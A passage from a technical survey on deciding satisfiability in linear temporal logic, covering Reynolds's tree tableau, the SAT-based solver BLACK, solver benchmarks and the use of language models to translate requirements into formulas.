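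- **TRANSITION.** If neither rule applies, move to the next step of the trace by adding one child. Its label contains A for each X A in the poised label and ¬A for each ¬X A.

The label of a poised node contains everything that the branch still requires of the future. LOOP's condition on labels ensures that v requires nothing that u did not, so the steps that followed u can also follow v, and the robot can repeat the steps from u to v forever. An eventuality could still be postponed on every round, so LOOP also requires each X-eventuality of u to come true within the round. Eventualities that first appear between u and v need no separate check, because each either comes true before v or is still pending at v. If it is pending, it is also in u's label, so the next round fulfils it.

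PRUNE needs three nodes with the same label, u, v and w, because it compares two stretches of the branch, from u to v and from v to w. If the second stretch fulfils nothing that the first did not, it was useless, because any continuation available at w was already available at v.

Reynolds adds an optional shortcut, PRUNE₀. It crosses a branch at the second occurrence of a label if the label contains at least one X-eventuality and none of them has come true since the first occurrence.

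### Rejecting an eventuality that never comes true

The formula G ¬dock ∧ F dock produces this tree when the rule for G goes first:

```
G ¬dock ∧ F dock
G ¬dock,  F dock
¬dock,  X G ¬dock,  F dock
├── ¬dock,  X G ¬dock,  dock              crossed by CONTRADICTION
└── ¬dock,  X G ¬dock,  X F dock          poised: u
    ---- step 1 ----
    G ¬dock,  F dock
    ¬dock,  X G ¬dock,  F dock
    ├── ¬dock,  X G ¬dock,  dock          crossed by CONTRADICTION
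    └── ¬dock,  X G ¬dock,  X F dock      poised: v
        ---- step 2 ----
        G ¬dock,  F dock
        ¬dock,  X G ¬dock,  F dock
        ├── ¬dock,  X G ¬dock,  dock      crossed by CONTRADICTION
        └── ¬dock,  X G ¬dock,  X F dock  poised: w, crossed by PRUNE
```

The label of u recurs at v, so LOOP would apply if the X-eventuality X F dock were fulfilled between u and v. It is not, because the nodes containing dock are all on other branches. PRUNE does not apply either, since the label has occurred only twice, so TRANSITION moves on to step 2. The label occurs for the third time at w. No X-eventuality is fulfilled between v and w, so PRUNE's condition holds trivially and the branch ends. Every leaf now has a cross, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

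The tree has thirteen nodes, four more than Wolper's graph for the same formula, because it repeats a label instead of drawing an edge back to the earlier node. With PRUNE₀, it would stop at v and have nine nodes, the same as the graph.

### Why the patrol needs the corridor three times

Three poised labels are enough to follow the patrol robot. Each also contains the five standing requirements with an X in front, omitted here.

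| Label | Robot's location | Other requirements on the future |
|---|---|---|
| A | room a | X c, X F b |
| B | room b | X c, X F a |
| C | corridor c | X F a, X F b |

GF a adds F a to the label at every step, and GF b adds F b. When the robot is in the corridor, it is in neither room, so the branch has to postpone both. When the robot is in room a, the branch fulfils F a and postpones F b, and the rule a → X c requires the robot to be in the corridor at the next step. One branch runs as follows.

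| Step | Label | What the rules do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | TRANSITION |
| 1 | A | TRANSITION |
| 2 | C | Label repeats, but b has not come true since step 0, so LOOP does not apply. TRANSITION |
| 3 | B | TRANSITION |
| 4 | C | Both a and b have come true since step 0. LOOP ticks the node |

PRUNE does not apply at step 4, even though C occurs there for the third time, because b came true between steps 2 and 4 but not between steps 0 and 2. PRUNE₀ does not apply at step 2, because a had come true. The ticked branch describes the trace c, a, c, b, repeated forever.

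If the procedure crossed every branch on which a label recurs without satisfying LOOP, it would reject this branch at step 2 and all the others as well, and would wrongly report that no such patrol exists. An acceptable loop must contain a visit to a and a visit to b. The step just before each visit is a corridor step whose label is exactly C, because a label that also contained X c would keep the robot in the corridor. The label C therefore occurs twice before any acceptable loop can close. *A One-Pass Tree-Shaped Tableau for LTL+Past* (Gigante, Montanari and Reynolds, 2017) makes the same point using a formula with two alternating eventualities.

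A limit of three occurrences per label would also fail. If the patrol had a third room, the corridor label would have to occur three times before the round was complete, so the loop could not close before its fourth occurrence. Reynolds mentions a loop check for a branching-time logic that stops at the third occurrence of any label, and notes that it would make an LTL procedure miss satisfying traces. PRUNE has no fixed limit and depends only on whether the latest stretch fulfilled anything new.

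PRUNE can reject the beginning of a trace that satisfies the specification. Suppose the robot visits room a twice before going to room b, so that it passes through c, a, c, a, c. The second visit to a fulfils nothing that the first did not, so PRUNE crosses the branch at step 4, although the robot could still go on to room b and satisfy the specification. The tableau still succeeds here because another branch takes the robot to room b at step 3. The completeness proof has to show that some branch always succeeds when the specification is satisfiable.

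### Soundness, termination and completeness

Soundness means that whenever a branch is ticked, a satisfying trace exists. Reynolds reads the trace off the ticked branch. Each use of TRANSITION marks the end of one step, and a proposition is true at that step if the poised label contains it. After a tick from EMPTY, the trace can continue in any way. After a tick from LOOP, it returns from the last step before v to the step of u. An induction on the structure of formulas then shows that every formula in a label is true at its step. The only difficult case is an eventuality A U B. If B never came true, X(A U B) would stay in the poised labels all the way round the loop, including u's, and LOOP's second condition would have required B to appear.

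Termination is also straightforward. Gigante and colleagues derive it from the finite number of possible labels and X-eventualities, and a short count limits how often a label can occur on a branch. Suppose a label containing m X-eventualities keeps recurring on a branch. From the third occurrence onwards, the branch survives PRUNE only if the latest stretch fulfilled an X-eventuality that had not already come true since the first occurrence. That can happen at most m times, and by then all m have come true and LOOP ticks the node, so no label can occur more than m + 2 times on one branch. For G ¬dock ∧ F dock, where m is 1, the limit is three, and the tree above reaches it. For the corridor label, where m is 2, it is four. Since a formula of length l allows at most 2^(4l) labels, every branch is finite, and so is the tree.

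The procedure needs to store only one branch at a time, but a branch can still be exponentially long. Gigante and colleagues point out that the procedure therefore needs exponential memory in the worst case, more than the problem requires. It takes about as many steps as Schwendimann's tableau. On a benchmark formula of 277 symbols, Reynolds's demonstration program took about 239,000 steps with the new rules and 242,000 with Schwendimann's. Each step is simpler, though, and separate processors can explore separate branches without exchanging data.

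Completeness, the guarantee that every satisfiable formula produces a tick, is the hard part to prove. Reynolds proves it by using any satisfying trace to guide a walk through a finished tree. The walk starts at the root and at step 0 of the trace. At each split it moves to a child whose formulas are all true at the current step, and at each TRANSITION it moves one step along the trace. It never reaches a contradiction, because every formula in the current label is true at the current step. If it reaches a node w that PRUNE has crossed, it jumps back up to v, which has the same label, and continues down from there without moving back along the trace.

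One patrol visits room a twice and then room b, in the order c, a, c, a, c, b, repeated forever. The walk follows this trace down to the corridor at step 4, where PRUNE has crossed the branch, and then jumps up to the corridor node at step 2. The trace next enters room b, so the walk moves down to room b and then to the corridor, where it reaches the tick from the table above.

It remains to show that the walk cannot keep jumping forever. Suppose it did.

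1. The tree is finite, so some jumps recur forever. Among these, choose one whose top node u is as high in the tree as possible, and call that node u₀. From some point on, the walk stays below u₀.
2. Every X-eventuality in u₀'s label is true on the trace, so the walk eventually comes to a node that fulfils it. Consider the first such node for one of them, X F B.
3. The walk can never again jump to a point above that node. Such a jump would go from a node w below it to a node v above it. B would then have come true between v and w but not between u and v, and PRUNE would not have crossed w.
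4. After a while, the walk is therefore below nodes that fulfil every X-eventuality of u₀. The next jump that involves u₀ must land on a node v below all of them. But then everything u₀ required has come true between u₀ and v, and LOOP would already have ticked v. This is a contradiction.

The proof works for any finished tree, so the procedure can apply the static rules and extend the branches in any order without changing the answer. It also need not take turns among the eventualities.

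Reynolds saw no way to simplify his completeness proof by choosing the shortest satisfying loop. Two years later, Geatti, Gigante and colleagues (2018), in *One-Pass and Tree-Shaped Tableau Systems for TPTL and TPTLb+Past*, gave a much simpler one that avoids his combinatorial argument. Their tableau is for a logic with explicit times, but on ordinary LTL formulas its rules work exactly as Reynolds's do.

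### Traces that end

Researchers in artificial intelligence increasingly interpret LTL on finite traces for robot missions that end. The last step of a finite trace has no next step, so X A is false there for any A. A second operator, weak next, is true at the last step and otherwise means the same as X. F A becomes "A, or X F A", while G A becomes "A, and weak next G A", because a trace that has ended can no longer violate G A.

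Geatti, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *SAT Meets Tableaux for Linear Temporal Logic Satisfiability*, adapt the tree tableau with three changes:

- They drop LOOP, since a finite trace cannot go round forever.
- They let EMPTY accept a poised node as soon as it contains no X-formulas. Weak-next formulas may remain, because the trace can simply stop.
- They optionally replace PRUNE with PRUNE-FIN, which rejects a branch at the second occurrence of a label.

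PRUNE-FIN is safe because the tree below the repeated label would be a copy of the tree below its earlier occurrence. Any way of finishing the trace from the later node is also available from the earlier one, so rejecting the later node loses nothing. This reasoning fails on infinite traces, where a branch succeeds by closing a loop. Whether the loop is acceptable depends on what came true on the way to the repeated label. For example, at the patrol's second corridor step, the visit to room a is part of the eventual loop.

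The patrol specification becomes unsatisfiable on finite traces. GF a requires a to be true at the last step, because F a must hold there and no later step exists. GF b requires the same of b, but the robot cannot be in both rooms at once. The tableau gives this result because A, B and C all contain X-formulas, so EMPTY never accepts a branch. For a mission that ends, the designer needs a different specification, such as F a ∧ F b.

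### Requirements about the past

Past operators cause trouble in a tree, as in a graph, because a later step can impose a condition on an earlier one. For example, X Y dock means that at step 1 the robot was previously at its dock. The label at step 0 is {X Y dock}, and TRANSITION gives {Y dock} at step 1. Y dock requires dock to be true at step 0, but the branch has already settled that step's label without dock.

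Gigante and colleagues first solved this with a YESTERDAY rule that revises the previous step. When a poised node contains Y A and the labels of the previous step do not contain A, the rule crosses the node and gives the previous poised node another child, whose label is that node's label with A added. In the example, this child has the label {X Y dock, dock}. The rule then does not cross the node at step 1, the next label is empty, and EMPTY ticks the branch.

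Geatti and colleagues replace the repair with a guess in advance. Before each use of TRANSITION, a rule called FORECAST collects every formula A for which Y A might come up later, and creates one child for each subset of them. For X Y dock, the only candidate is dock, so the node at step 0 gets two children, one with dock added and one without. YESTERDAY then only has to reject branches where the guess was wrong, and any branch that contains Y A at step 0. For G(deliver → O request), the only candidate is O request, so FORECAST doubles the number of branches at each step. With k candidates it creates 2^k children each time, perhaps most of them useless, but the tree never has to change a completed step.

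Past operators also require a stricter condition for LOOP. With only future operators, u's label may contain more than v's. Once past operators are allowed, formulas at the step after u may refer to the previous step, which is u's on the first round and v's on every later round. The label of v must therefore contain everything in u's, so the version for past operators requires the two labels to be equal.

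### Closed tableaux that serve as proofs

Anyone can check a satisfying trace by evaluating the formula on it. An answer of "unsatisfiable", on which every proof of entailment rests, is harder to check. In the single-moment tableau, every branch of an unsatisfiable formula ends in a visible contradiction. But in the tree for G ¬dock ∧ F dock, the label of the last leaf, {¬dock, X G ¬dock, X F dock}, contains no formula together with its negation, and the leaf has a cross only because of PRUNE. A program can confirm that PRUNE's condition holds there, but concluding that the formula is unsatisfiable then depends on the long completeness argument above.

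In a sequent calculus, each line of a proof states that certain premises entail a conclusion, and follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. In classical logic, a closed tableau read from the bottom up is such a proof. Traditional sequent calculi for temporal logic do not correspond to tableaux in this way. According to Gaintzarain Ibarmia, they need either a rule with infinitely many premises or an invariant, a formula that stays true from each step to the next and prevents the eventuality from coming true. Somebody has to find the invariant, which makes the proofs hard to automate.

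The thesis restores the connection with a different rule for until. Suppose a label contains A U B, and let Δ be the other formulas in the label. The rule replaces A U B with one of two alternatives:

- B
- A, ¬B and X((A ∧ ¬Δ) U B), where ¬Δ is the negation of the conjunction of all the formulas in Δ.

If the branch postpones B, it must therefore avoid returning to the present situation before B comes true. The rule is legitimate because any trace on which Δ and A U B hold can be shortened to start at the last step before the first B where all of Δ is true. Δ and A U B still hold at the new start, and Δ does not recur before B. (If B is already true at the start of the original trace, the first alternative applies.) The shortened trace may differ from the original, but satisfiability only requires that some trace exists.

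For F B, the postponing alternative becomes ¬B and X(¬Δ U B). Applied to the familiar example, with G ¬dock as Δ, it gives this tableau:

```
G ¬dock,  F dock
├── G ¬dock,  dock
│   ¬dock,  X G ¬dock,  dock                      closed: dock and ¬dock
└── G ¬dock,  ¬dock,  X(¬G ¬dock U dock)
    ¬dock,  X G ¬dock,  X(¬G ¬dock U dock)
    ---- step 1 ----
    G ¬dock,  ¬G ¬dock U dock
    ├── G ¬dock,  dock
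    │   ¬dock,  X G ¬dock,  dock                  closed: dock and ¬dock
    └── G ¬dock,  ¬G ¬dock,  ¬dock,  X(¬G ¬dock U dock)

closed: G ¬dock and ¬G ¬dock
```

At step 1, G ¬dock is still true, but the new until-formula allows further delay only if G ¬dock is false. Every branch ends in a contradiction before any label occurs three times.

The contradiction can take longer to appear. The thesis gives a systematic procedure that applies the new rule to one eventuality until it comes true, while the others follow the ordinary rule. It then selects another, so that none waits forever. Only finitely many contexts Δ are possible, so if an eventuality can never come true, the branch must at some point return to a context that the eventuality's until-formula excludes. Every postponement adds another negated context, which makes the formulas longer. Gaintzarain Ibarmia describes the new rule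 as computationally demanding and therefore keeps the ordinary one as well.

Each rule of this tableau corresponds to an inference rule of a sequent calculus, so a closed tableau turns into a proof. The closed tableau above, read from the bottom up, proves that G ¬dock entails ¬F dock. The thesis also derives G p from p and G(p → X p). With dock for p, this is the argument about the robot that can never leave its dock, for which Wolper's graph tableau needed E3. Nobody has to supply an invariant for the sequent proof, and each line follows from the lines above it by a single rule. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs line by line, can verify such a proof without repeating the search or trusting the program that found it.

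## Searching the tree tableau with a SAT solver

A program that builds the tree tableau node by node can spend most of its time on choices that don't affect the answer. Suppose we add F low, which says that the battery runs low at some point, to the delivery robot's requirements R1 to R4. R1 then requires the robot to go to its dock and R4 requires it to stay away, so the formula is unsatisfiable. R2 and R3 concern deliveries and play no part in this conflict, but the tableau still has to satisfy them at every step. It has at least five ways of doing so, such as no request and no delivery, or no request and an open door, and the program reaches the same conflict about the dock under each of them. PRUNE cannot cross a branch before the third step, and by then the tree has at least 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 poised nodes.

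*Leviathan* (2016), by Bertello, Gigante and colleagues, describes the first fast implementation of Reynolds's rules. The program explores one branch at a time and stores only that branch. It keeps each label as a row of bits, so it can find every contradiction between a proposition and its negation with a few machine operations on whole rows. To apply PRUNE, it compares the current node with only the first and latest earlier nodes that have the same label. This is enough because the stretch between those two contains the stretch between any other pair of earlier nodes with that label, so if any pair justifies crossing the branch, they do too.

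Leviathan was often about as fast as competing solvers on 3,723 test formulas, with a 30-minute limit for each. It was among the fastest on a group of formulas that specify foraging robots, but it ran out of time on every formula in a group that describes a lift. Bertello and colleagues call tableaux "notoriously weak" on formulas with a large propositional part, and suggest using a SAT solver inside the search.

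### Adding processors

The branches of Reynolds's tree do not depend on one another, so many processors can search them in parallel. McCabe-Dansted and Reynolds (2017) did this in *A Parallel Linear Temporal Logic Tableau* by adding 51 lines of code to Leviathan. Every job builds the top of the tree, down to a fixed depth such as 18, and then continues only its own share of the branches. The jobs never exchange data. The formula is satisfiable as soon as one job finds a tick, and unsatisfiable once all jobs have finished without one.

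For unsatisfiable formulas, the program must build the whole tree, so dividing the work helped. With 88 jobs, the median speed-up on the hardest of these formulas was about 45. For satisfiable formulas the median speed-up was about 1, although a few ran much faster because one job happened to start near a tick. One formula took 115 seconds with either one or eight jobs, and 0.04 seconds with 88.

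Extra processors did not make up for a poor method, however. The graph tableau in the program pltl showed in under four seconds that one formula was unsatisfiable. McCabe-Dansted and Reynolds split Leviathan's work on the same formula into 224,984 jobs, and one of the first was still running after several minutes. They conclude that new algorithms are more promising than parallel versions of old ones.

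### Turning the tree into a propositional formula

BLACK, a solver by Luca Geatti, Nicola Gigante, Angelo Montanari and Gabriele Venturato, uses Reynolds's rules without building his tree. For a given depth k, it writes one formula of ordinary propositional logic that describes all the branches up to step k, and passes it to a SAT solver. If the SAT solver finds no suitable branch, BLACK increases k and tries again.

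Geatti and colleagues first push negations inwards until they apply only to atomic propositions. This requires one more operator, release. A R B is true when B holds up to and including the step at which A becomes true, or forever if A never does. They then rewrite the formula into its stepped normal form, snf, which separates what must hold now from what must hold at the next step:

| Formula | Stepped normal form |
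|---|---|
| p, ¬p or X A | unchanged |
| A ∧ B | snf(A) ∧ snf(B) |
| A ∨ B | snf(A) ∨ snf(B) |
| A U B | snf(B) ∨ (snf(A) ∧ X(A U B)) |
| A R B | snf(B) ∧ (snf(A) ∨ X(A R B)) |

For the two most common operators, this gives snf(F A) = snf(A) ∨ X F A and snf(G A) = snf(A) ∧ X G A. The tableau rules are based on the same identities, but a tableau applies them one at a time and splits the branch at each "or", while the stepped normal form applies them all at once and leaves every "or" in place.

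The familiar formula G ¬dock ∧ F dock becomes

(¬dock ∧ X G ¬dock) ∧ (dock ∨ X F dock)

A SAT solver accepts only propositional formulas, which cannot contain X, so BLACK replaces each formula that begins with X with a new proposition, called a stand-in. Let g be the stand-in for X G ¬dock and f the stand-in for X F dock. BLACK also makes a separate copy of every proposition for each step, so dock₀ means "the robot is at its dock at step 0" and f₀ means "F dock must hold at step 1".

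The k-unraveling U(k) describes steps 0 to k:

- U(0) is snf of the whole formula, with every proposition numbered 0.
- U(k+1) is U(k) together with one equivalence for each stand-in. The equivalence for X A states that the stand-in is true at step k exactly when snf(A) is true at step k+1.

In the example,

U(0) = ¬dock₀ ∧ g₀ ∧ (dock₀ ∨ f₀)

U(1) = U(0) ∧ (g₀ ↔ (¬dock₁ ∧ g₁)) ∧ (f₀ ↔ (dock₁ ∨ f₁))

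Every assignment that satisfies U(k) gives a branch of the tree, which starts at the root and moves at each split to a child whose formulas the assignment makes true. Conversely, any branch that gets past step k without a contradiction gives an assignment that satisfies U(k). CONTRADICTION needs no encoding, because no assignment makes dock₀ both true and false.

The SAT encoding grows more slowly than the tree. For R1 to R4 and F low, each further step adds 12 propositions (the five atomic ones and seven stand-ins) and seven equivalences to the encoding, but multiplies the branches of the tree by at least five. The SAT solver's search still takes exponential time in the worst case. But when a modern solver reaches a contradiction, it works out which choices caused it and adds a clause that excludes that combination. For example, a conflict between the battery and the dock then rules out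 all the branches that contain it, whatever happens at the door.

### Three tests at each depth

At each depth k, starting from 0, BLACK asks the SAT solver up to three questions.

1. **Is U(k) satisfiable?** If it is not, every branch has run into a contradiction, and BLACK answers "unsatisfiable".
2. **Is there an accepted branch?** BLACK adds to U(k) the condition that either EMPTY or LOOP applies at step k. EMPTY applies if every stand-in is false at step k. LOOP applies if there is an earlier step l where exactly the same stand-ins are true as at step k, and every eventuality still postponed at step k comes true somewhere between steps l+1 and k. If the result is satisfiable, so is the original formula.
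3. **Does any branch escape PRUNE?** BLACK adds to U(k) the condition that PRUNE applies at none of the steps 0 to k. PRUNE applies at step i if there are earlier steps l and j, in that order, with the same stand-ins true at l, j and i, and if every postponed eventuality that comes true between j+1 and i also came true between l+1 and j. If the result is unsatisfiable, BLACK answers "unsatisfiable".

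If none of the tests gives an answer, BLACK moves on to k+1.

Reynolds's rules compare whole labels, but the encoded versions compare only the variables that stand in for "next" formulas. This is safe because a step passes nothing else to the next one. Two steps that differ only in whether the door is open therefore count as a repetition, although the explicit tableau may give them different labels.

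For G ¬dock ∧ F dock, U(0) makes dock₀ false and g₀ true, which forces f₀ to be true. The equivalences then force the same values at steps 1 and 2, so the SAT solver has only one possible assignment at each depth.

| k | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | satisfiable | unsatisfiable: g₀ and f₀ are true, and there is no earlier step to loop to | satisfiable: PRUNE needs three steps |
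| 1 | satisfiable | unsatisfiable: step 1 repeats step 0, but dock₁ is false and f₁ is true | satisfiable: PRUNE needs three steps |
| 2 | satisfiable | unsatisfiable: dock is still false at every step | **unsatisfiable**: steps 0, 1 and 2 have the same stand-ins, and no eventuality came true between steps 1 and 2 |

The third test fails at k = 2, so BLACK returns "unsatisfiable". The explicit tableau crossed its last branch at the same step and for the same reason.

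Some unsatisfiable formulas never need the third test. For example, G ¬dock ∧ X dock fails the first test at k = 1, because the first conjunct makes dock₁ false and the second makes it true.

### Why the third test makes the method complete

With only the first two tests, BLACK would run forever on G ¬dock ∧ F dock. The table would continue with the same two results at every depth from k = 3 on. The first test would always find the contradiction-free branch on which the robot postpones docking, and the second would always find that docking had not happened.

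Bounded model checking, a widely used method for finding errors in system models, searches for a counterexample of length at most k and then raises k. It can therefore find an error but cannot by itself show that there is none. One remedy is to compute in advance a length beyond which no new counterexample can appear. Geatti and colleagues point out that this is usually very hard and may require solving a quantified Boolean formula, a harder kind of problem than those SAT solvers handle. A general theoretical bound is too large to use, since some short formulas are satisfied only by exponentially long traces.

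The third test needs no such bound. When it fails at depth k, every branch either contains a contradiction or meets PRUNE by step k. No branch can have been accepted by then, because the second test would have found it at the depth where it ended. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the third test must fail at some depth, because Reynolds's tree is finite and a contradiction or PRUNE closes every branch. Geatti and colleagues use this argument, together with the soundness and completeness of the underlying tableau, to prove that BLACK always stops with the right answer.

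They also point out that the same encoding would not work for Schwendimann's tableau, because an assignment describes only one branch and his method has to combine several.

### Reading off a satisfying trace

When the second test succeeds, the SAT solver's assignment gives the satisfying trace. For example, dock₃ is true if the robot is at its dock at step 3 and false otherwise. The patrol robot's specification first passes the second test at k = 4, the step at which LOOP ticked the explicit branch. The solver could return that branch, with the robot in c, a, c, b and c at steps 0 to 4 and the loop condition true for l = 0. The trace is then step 0 followed by steps 1 to 4 repeated forever.

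BLACK finds l by adding a proposition for each possible loop and looking for the first that is true. Geatti and colleagues write that the loop starts at step l, but the part that can safely repeat runs from l+1 to k. For example, dock ∧ X G ¬dock passes the second test at k = 1 with l = 0, because its only stand-in, X G ¬dock, is true at both steps. Repeating step 1 forever gives a correct trace, in which the robot leaves its dock and never returns, whereas repeating steps 0 and 1 would bring the robot back to its dock and violate the formula.

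The test can also succeed through EMPTY. For F dock ∧ F deliver, this happens at k = 0, where the robot delivers a parcel while at its dock. The formula allows this, although its author may not have intended it to.

### Keeping what the solver has learned

The SAT problems at consecutive depths are nearly identical, so restarting the solver each time would repeat work. BLACK therefore keeps one solver running and permanently adds to it the equivalences for each new step and the ban on PRUNE. The condition for an accepted branch applies to only one depth, so BLACK adds it as a temporary assumption, which the solver drops after that check. The solver can keep the clauses it has learned and use them at greater depths.

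Past operators are easier to handle here than in the explicit tree, which surprised Geatti and colleagues. The tree needs the FORECAST rule to make guesses that the solver already makes when it assigns truth values. For G(deliver → O request), BLACK only adds a proposition that stands for Y O request. This proposition is false at step 0 and, at each later step, true exactly when O request was true one step earlier.

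On finite traces, the second test drops LOOP and the third uses PRUNE-FIN, which needs two matching steps where PRUNE needs three. This reduces the size of the encoding, because PRUNE has to allow for every triple of steps, and steps 0 to 100 contain 166,650 triples but only 5,050 pairs.

### How fast the solvers are

Comparisons of LTL solvers have rarely found a single best one. In 2010 Kristin Rozier and Moshe Vardi tested satisfiability by reducing it to model checking, and found that symbolic tools, which represent sets of states as formulas, clearly outperformed explicit tools, which list states individually. A year later Viktor Schuppan and Luthfi Darmawan compared model checkers, tableaux and resolution provers on a much broader collection of formulas. No solver dominated the others or solved every formula. Solvers that look for satisfying traces and solvers that look for proofs of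 unsatisfiability did well on different problems, and a combination of two solvers solved noticeably more formulas.

Geatti and colleagues tested BLACK on 4,181 formulas. Most came from Schuppan and Darmawan's collection, and the rest were translated from statements in a temporal description logic, a language for facts and rules that change over time. Each solver ran with its default settings and had five minutes and 3 GB of memory per formula. BLACK used Z3 as its SAT solver.

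| Compared with | Method | Result for BLACK |
|---|---|---|
| pltl | graph tableau and Schwendimann's tree | considerably better on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas |
| Leviathan | Reynolds's tree, built explicitly | considerably better on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas |
| nuXmv, SBMC mode | bounded model checking with a completeness check | better |
| nuXmv, K-liveness mode | model checking that looks for a limit on how often the eventualities can come true | better on satisfiable formulas, worse on unsatisfiable ones |
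| Aalta 2 | graph whose states a SAT solver constructs | better on satisfiable formulas, worse on unsatisfiable ones |

The comparison with Leviathan is the most direct test of the idea behind BLACK, because both programs search the same tree by the same rules. Some of BLACK's gain may come from other engineering, but the result is consistent with Bertello and colleagues' diagnosis that the propositional choices were the bottleneck.

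BLACK loses because, to answer "unsatisfiable", it usually has to reach a depth at which PRUNE applies everywhere, and the formula for the third test grows with the cube of k. Geatti and colleagues think that an encoding of linear size, like those that exist for bounded model checking, would speed this up greatly. For now, BLACK is well suited to confirming that a set of requirements is consistent, because a consistent set is satisfiable. If a specification S entails a requirement R, however, S ∧ ¬R is unsatisfiable, and Aalta or nuXmv's K-liveness mode may be the better choice.

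Aalta 2, introduced in *SAT-based Explicit LTL Reasoning* (2015), also uses a SAT solver. It uses the solver to find states and transitions and builds a graph from them, whereas BLACK uses its solver to find a whole branch. At the time, Aalta 2 outperformed both its tableau-based predecessor and nuXmv.

BLACK did comparatively well on formulas with past operators, 1,300 of them random and 240 encoding counters. On these it again beat nuXmv's SBMC mode and was competitive with K-liveness. It did worst on finite traces, where it was compared with the solver LTL2SAT and a finite-trace version of Aalta.

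### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

BLACK has also been used to monitor running systems. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, built a monitor that rewrites the requirement after each observed step into what the rest of the run must satisfy, then calls BLACK to check whether any continuation can satisfy it. Suppose the delivery robot must eventually deliver a parcel, but must never deliver once its battery has run low. If the battery runs low before the delivery, the remaining requirement includes F deliver ∧ G ¬deliver. BLACK finds this unsatisfiable, so the monitor can report a permanent violation immediately, although the robot has not yet done anything forbidden.

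The usual alternative is to compile the requirement into a finite automaton before the run starts. On 3,637 pairs of requirements and recorded business processes, with three minutes for each, the automaton method finished 2,621 and the BLACK-based monitor finished 3,535. Running both at once finished 3,577. Where both methods finished, the automaton method was about twice as fast on average, but most of its timeouts came while it was still building the automaton. The monitor spent 62 per cent of its time on satisfiability checks. In every case where the monitor timed out and the automaton method did not, the final verdict was permanent, which requires a proof of unsatisfiability. Winkler and colleagues think these proofs probably caused the timeouts, which agrees with BLACK's earlier results.

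Tests on logics whose temporal operators have time limits also show that the propositional part matters. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) compares a tree tableau with an encoding for Z3 on 63 sets of requirements adapted from NASA and Boeing projects and on 8,000 random formulas. Z3 was faster on some of the NASA and Boeing sets, possibly because they have a large propositional part. *STLSat* (2026), which offers an improved tableau and two encodings as alternative engines, reports a similar result on the same suite, where one of the encodings did best and solved 62 of the sets within 80 seconds. The other encoding was the slowest engine on average, but only it solved a benchmark called Aerospace within the time limit.

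### Wrong answers

A fast solver is of little use if it gives wrong answers, as some do. In Geatti and colleagues' finite-trace tests, LTL2SAT disagreed with both BLACK and Aalta on 468 of 6,113 formulas.

Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2024), in *SpecBCFuzz*, looked for such errors systematically. They computed boundary conditions for 25 published specifications. A boundary condition is an event that makes a consistent set of goals contradictory, though the goals remain satisfiable if any one of them is dropped. F low is a boundary condition for R1 and R4. The robot can obey both if its battery never runs low, but once the battery runs low it can obey either one but not both. A solver must take every goal into account to recognise the contradiction, so such formulas make good tests. Carvalho and colleagues varied the specifications slightly, added the boundary conditions and compared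 the answers of different solvers.

Tests of 21 configurations of four solvers found faults in 18. Only Aalta and pltl were reported to give wrong answers. Aalta and NuSMV's bounded mode sometimes answered differently when run again on the same formula. BLACK crashed on some formulas, and some of its versions were much slower than others. The only solver with no faults in any version was NuSMV in the mode that represents sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compact kind of graph.

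An answer of "unsatisfiable" is harder to check than a satisfying trace, so it makes sense to also run a second solver that uses a different method.

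## Checking that a set of requirements is consistent

Engineers usually write requirements in ordinary sentences, which a person or program must translate into formulas before a solver can check them. A translation error can make a consistent set of requirements look contradictory or hide a real contradiction.

### Patterns and structured English

Most requirements take one of a few recurring forms. In 1999 Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a catalogue of these forms, known as property specification patterns. A pattern combines a body, which fixes what has to happen, with a scope, which fixes the part of the run where it applies. The version that Narizzano, Pulina and colleagues (2019), in *Property Specification Patterns at Work*, use has 55 such combinations, each with a set sentence in structured English and a set LTL formula. For the delivery robot, the response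 pattern gives these formulas under three of the scopes:

| Scope | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Globally | Every request eventually leads to a delivery | G(request → F deliver) |
| After the battery runs low | From then on, every request eventually leads to a delivery | G(low → G(request → F deliver)) |
| Before the battery runs low | Every request leads to a delivery before the battery first runs low | F low → ((request → (¬low U (deliver ∧ ¬low))) U low) |

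For R2, in the first row, an engineer writes "Globally, it is always the case that if request holds, then deliver eventually holds", and a program looks up the formula. The last row best shows why patterns are useful, since few people would write that formula correctly by hand.

The drawback of using patterns is that they restrict the language. Narizzano and colleagues had to extend the patterns to express a limit on a robot's joint angle. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, make a similar point about structured languages in general, including FRETish, the restricted English used by the requirements tool FRET. Engineers have to learn the templates and know where they fail, and most industrial documents are in ordinary prose.

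### Language models as translators

Newcomb and Ochoa gave 15 requirements from real software documents to six general-purpose language models, five times each, and judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 did best, with 83 per cent correct, and GPT 5-mini did worst, with 63 per cent. Newer models have come out, so the kinds of mistake matter more than the scores.

The hardest requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions. Only 17 per cent of the translations were correct, mostly because the models reversed the implication. The same mistake in R3, which lets the robot hand over parcels only while the door is open, would give G(open → deliver) instead of G(deliver → open). The reversed formula looks plausible, but it permits deliveries through a closed door and requires one whenever the door is open. It is also satisfiable together with R1, R2 and R4, so a consistency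 check would not detect the error.

"Unless" causes trouble too. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) examined 112 requirements from two aerospace systems and found that models were good at identifying the propositions but weak at combining them. In one example, GPT-4o translated "unless" as a plain negation when it meant "until a condition occurs". If "the robot stays at its dock unless there is a request" is translated with a plain negation, as G(¬request → dock), the robot must be at its dock at every step without a request. If "unless" means "until", the robot no longer has to be at its dock from the first request onward.

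A program can run some cheap tests on each formula before anyone looks at it. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) reject any formula that is unsatisfiable, because nothing could meet it, and any that is valid, because it rules nothing out. They trained a translator on about 200,000 pairs of requirements and formulas and counted an output as correct only if it was equivalent to the reference formula. By this strict measure 27.8 per cent of the outputs were correct. The wrong ones divide as follows:

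| Kind of wrong output | Share of wrong outputs | Caught by the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| not a well-formed formula | 8.7% | yes |
| unsatisfiable | 12.3% | yes |
| valid | 7.4% | yes |
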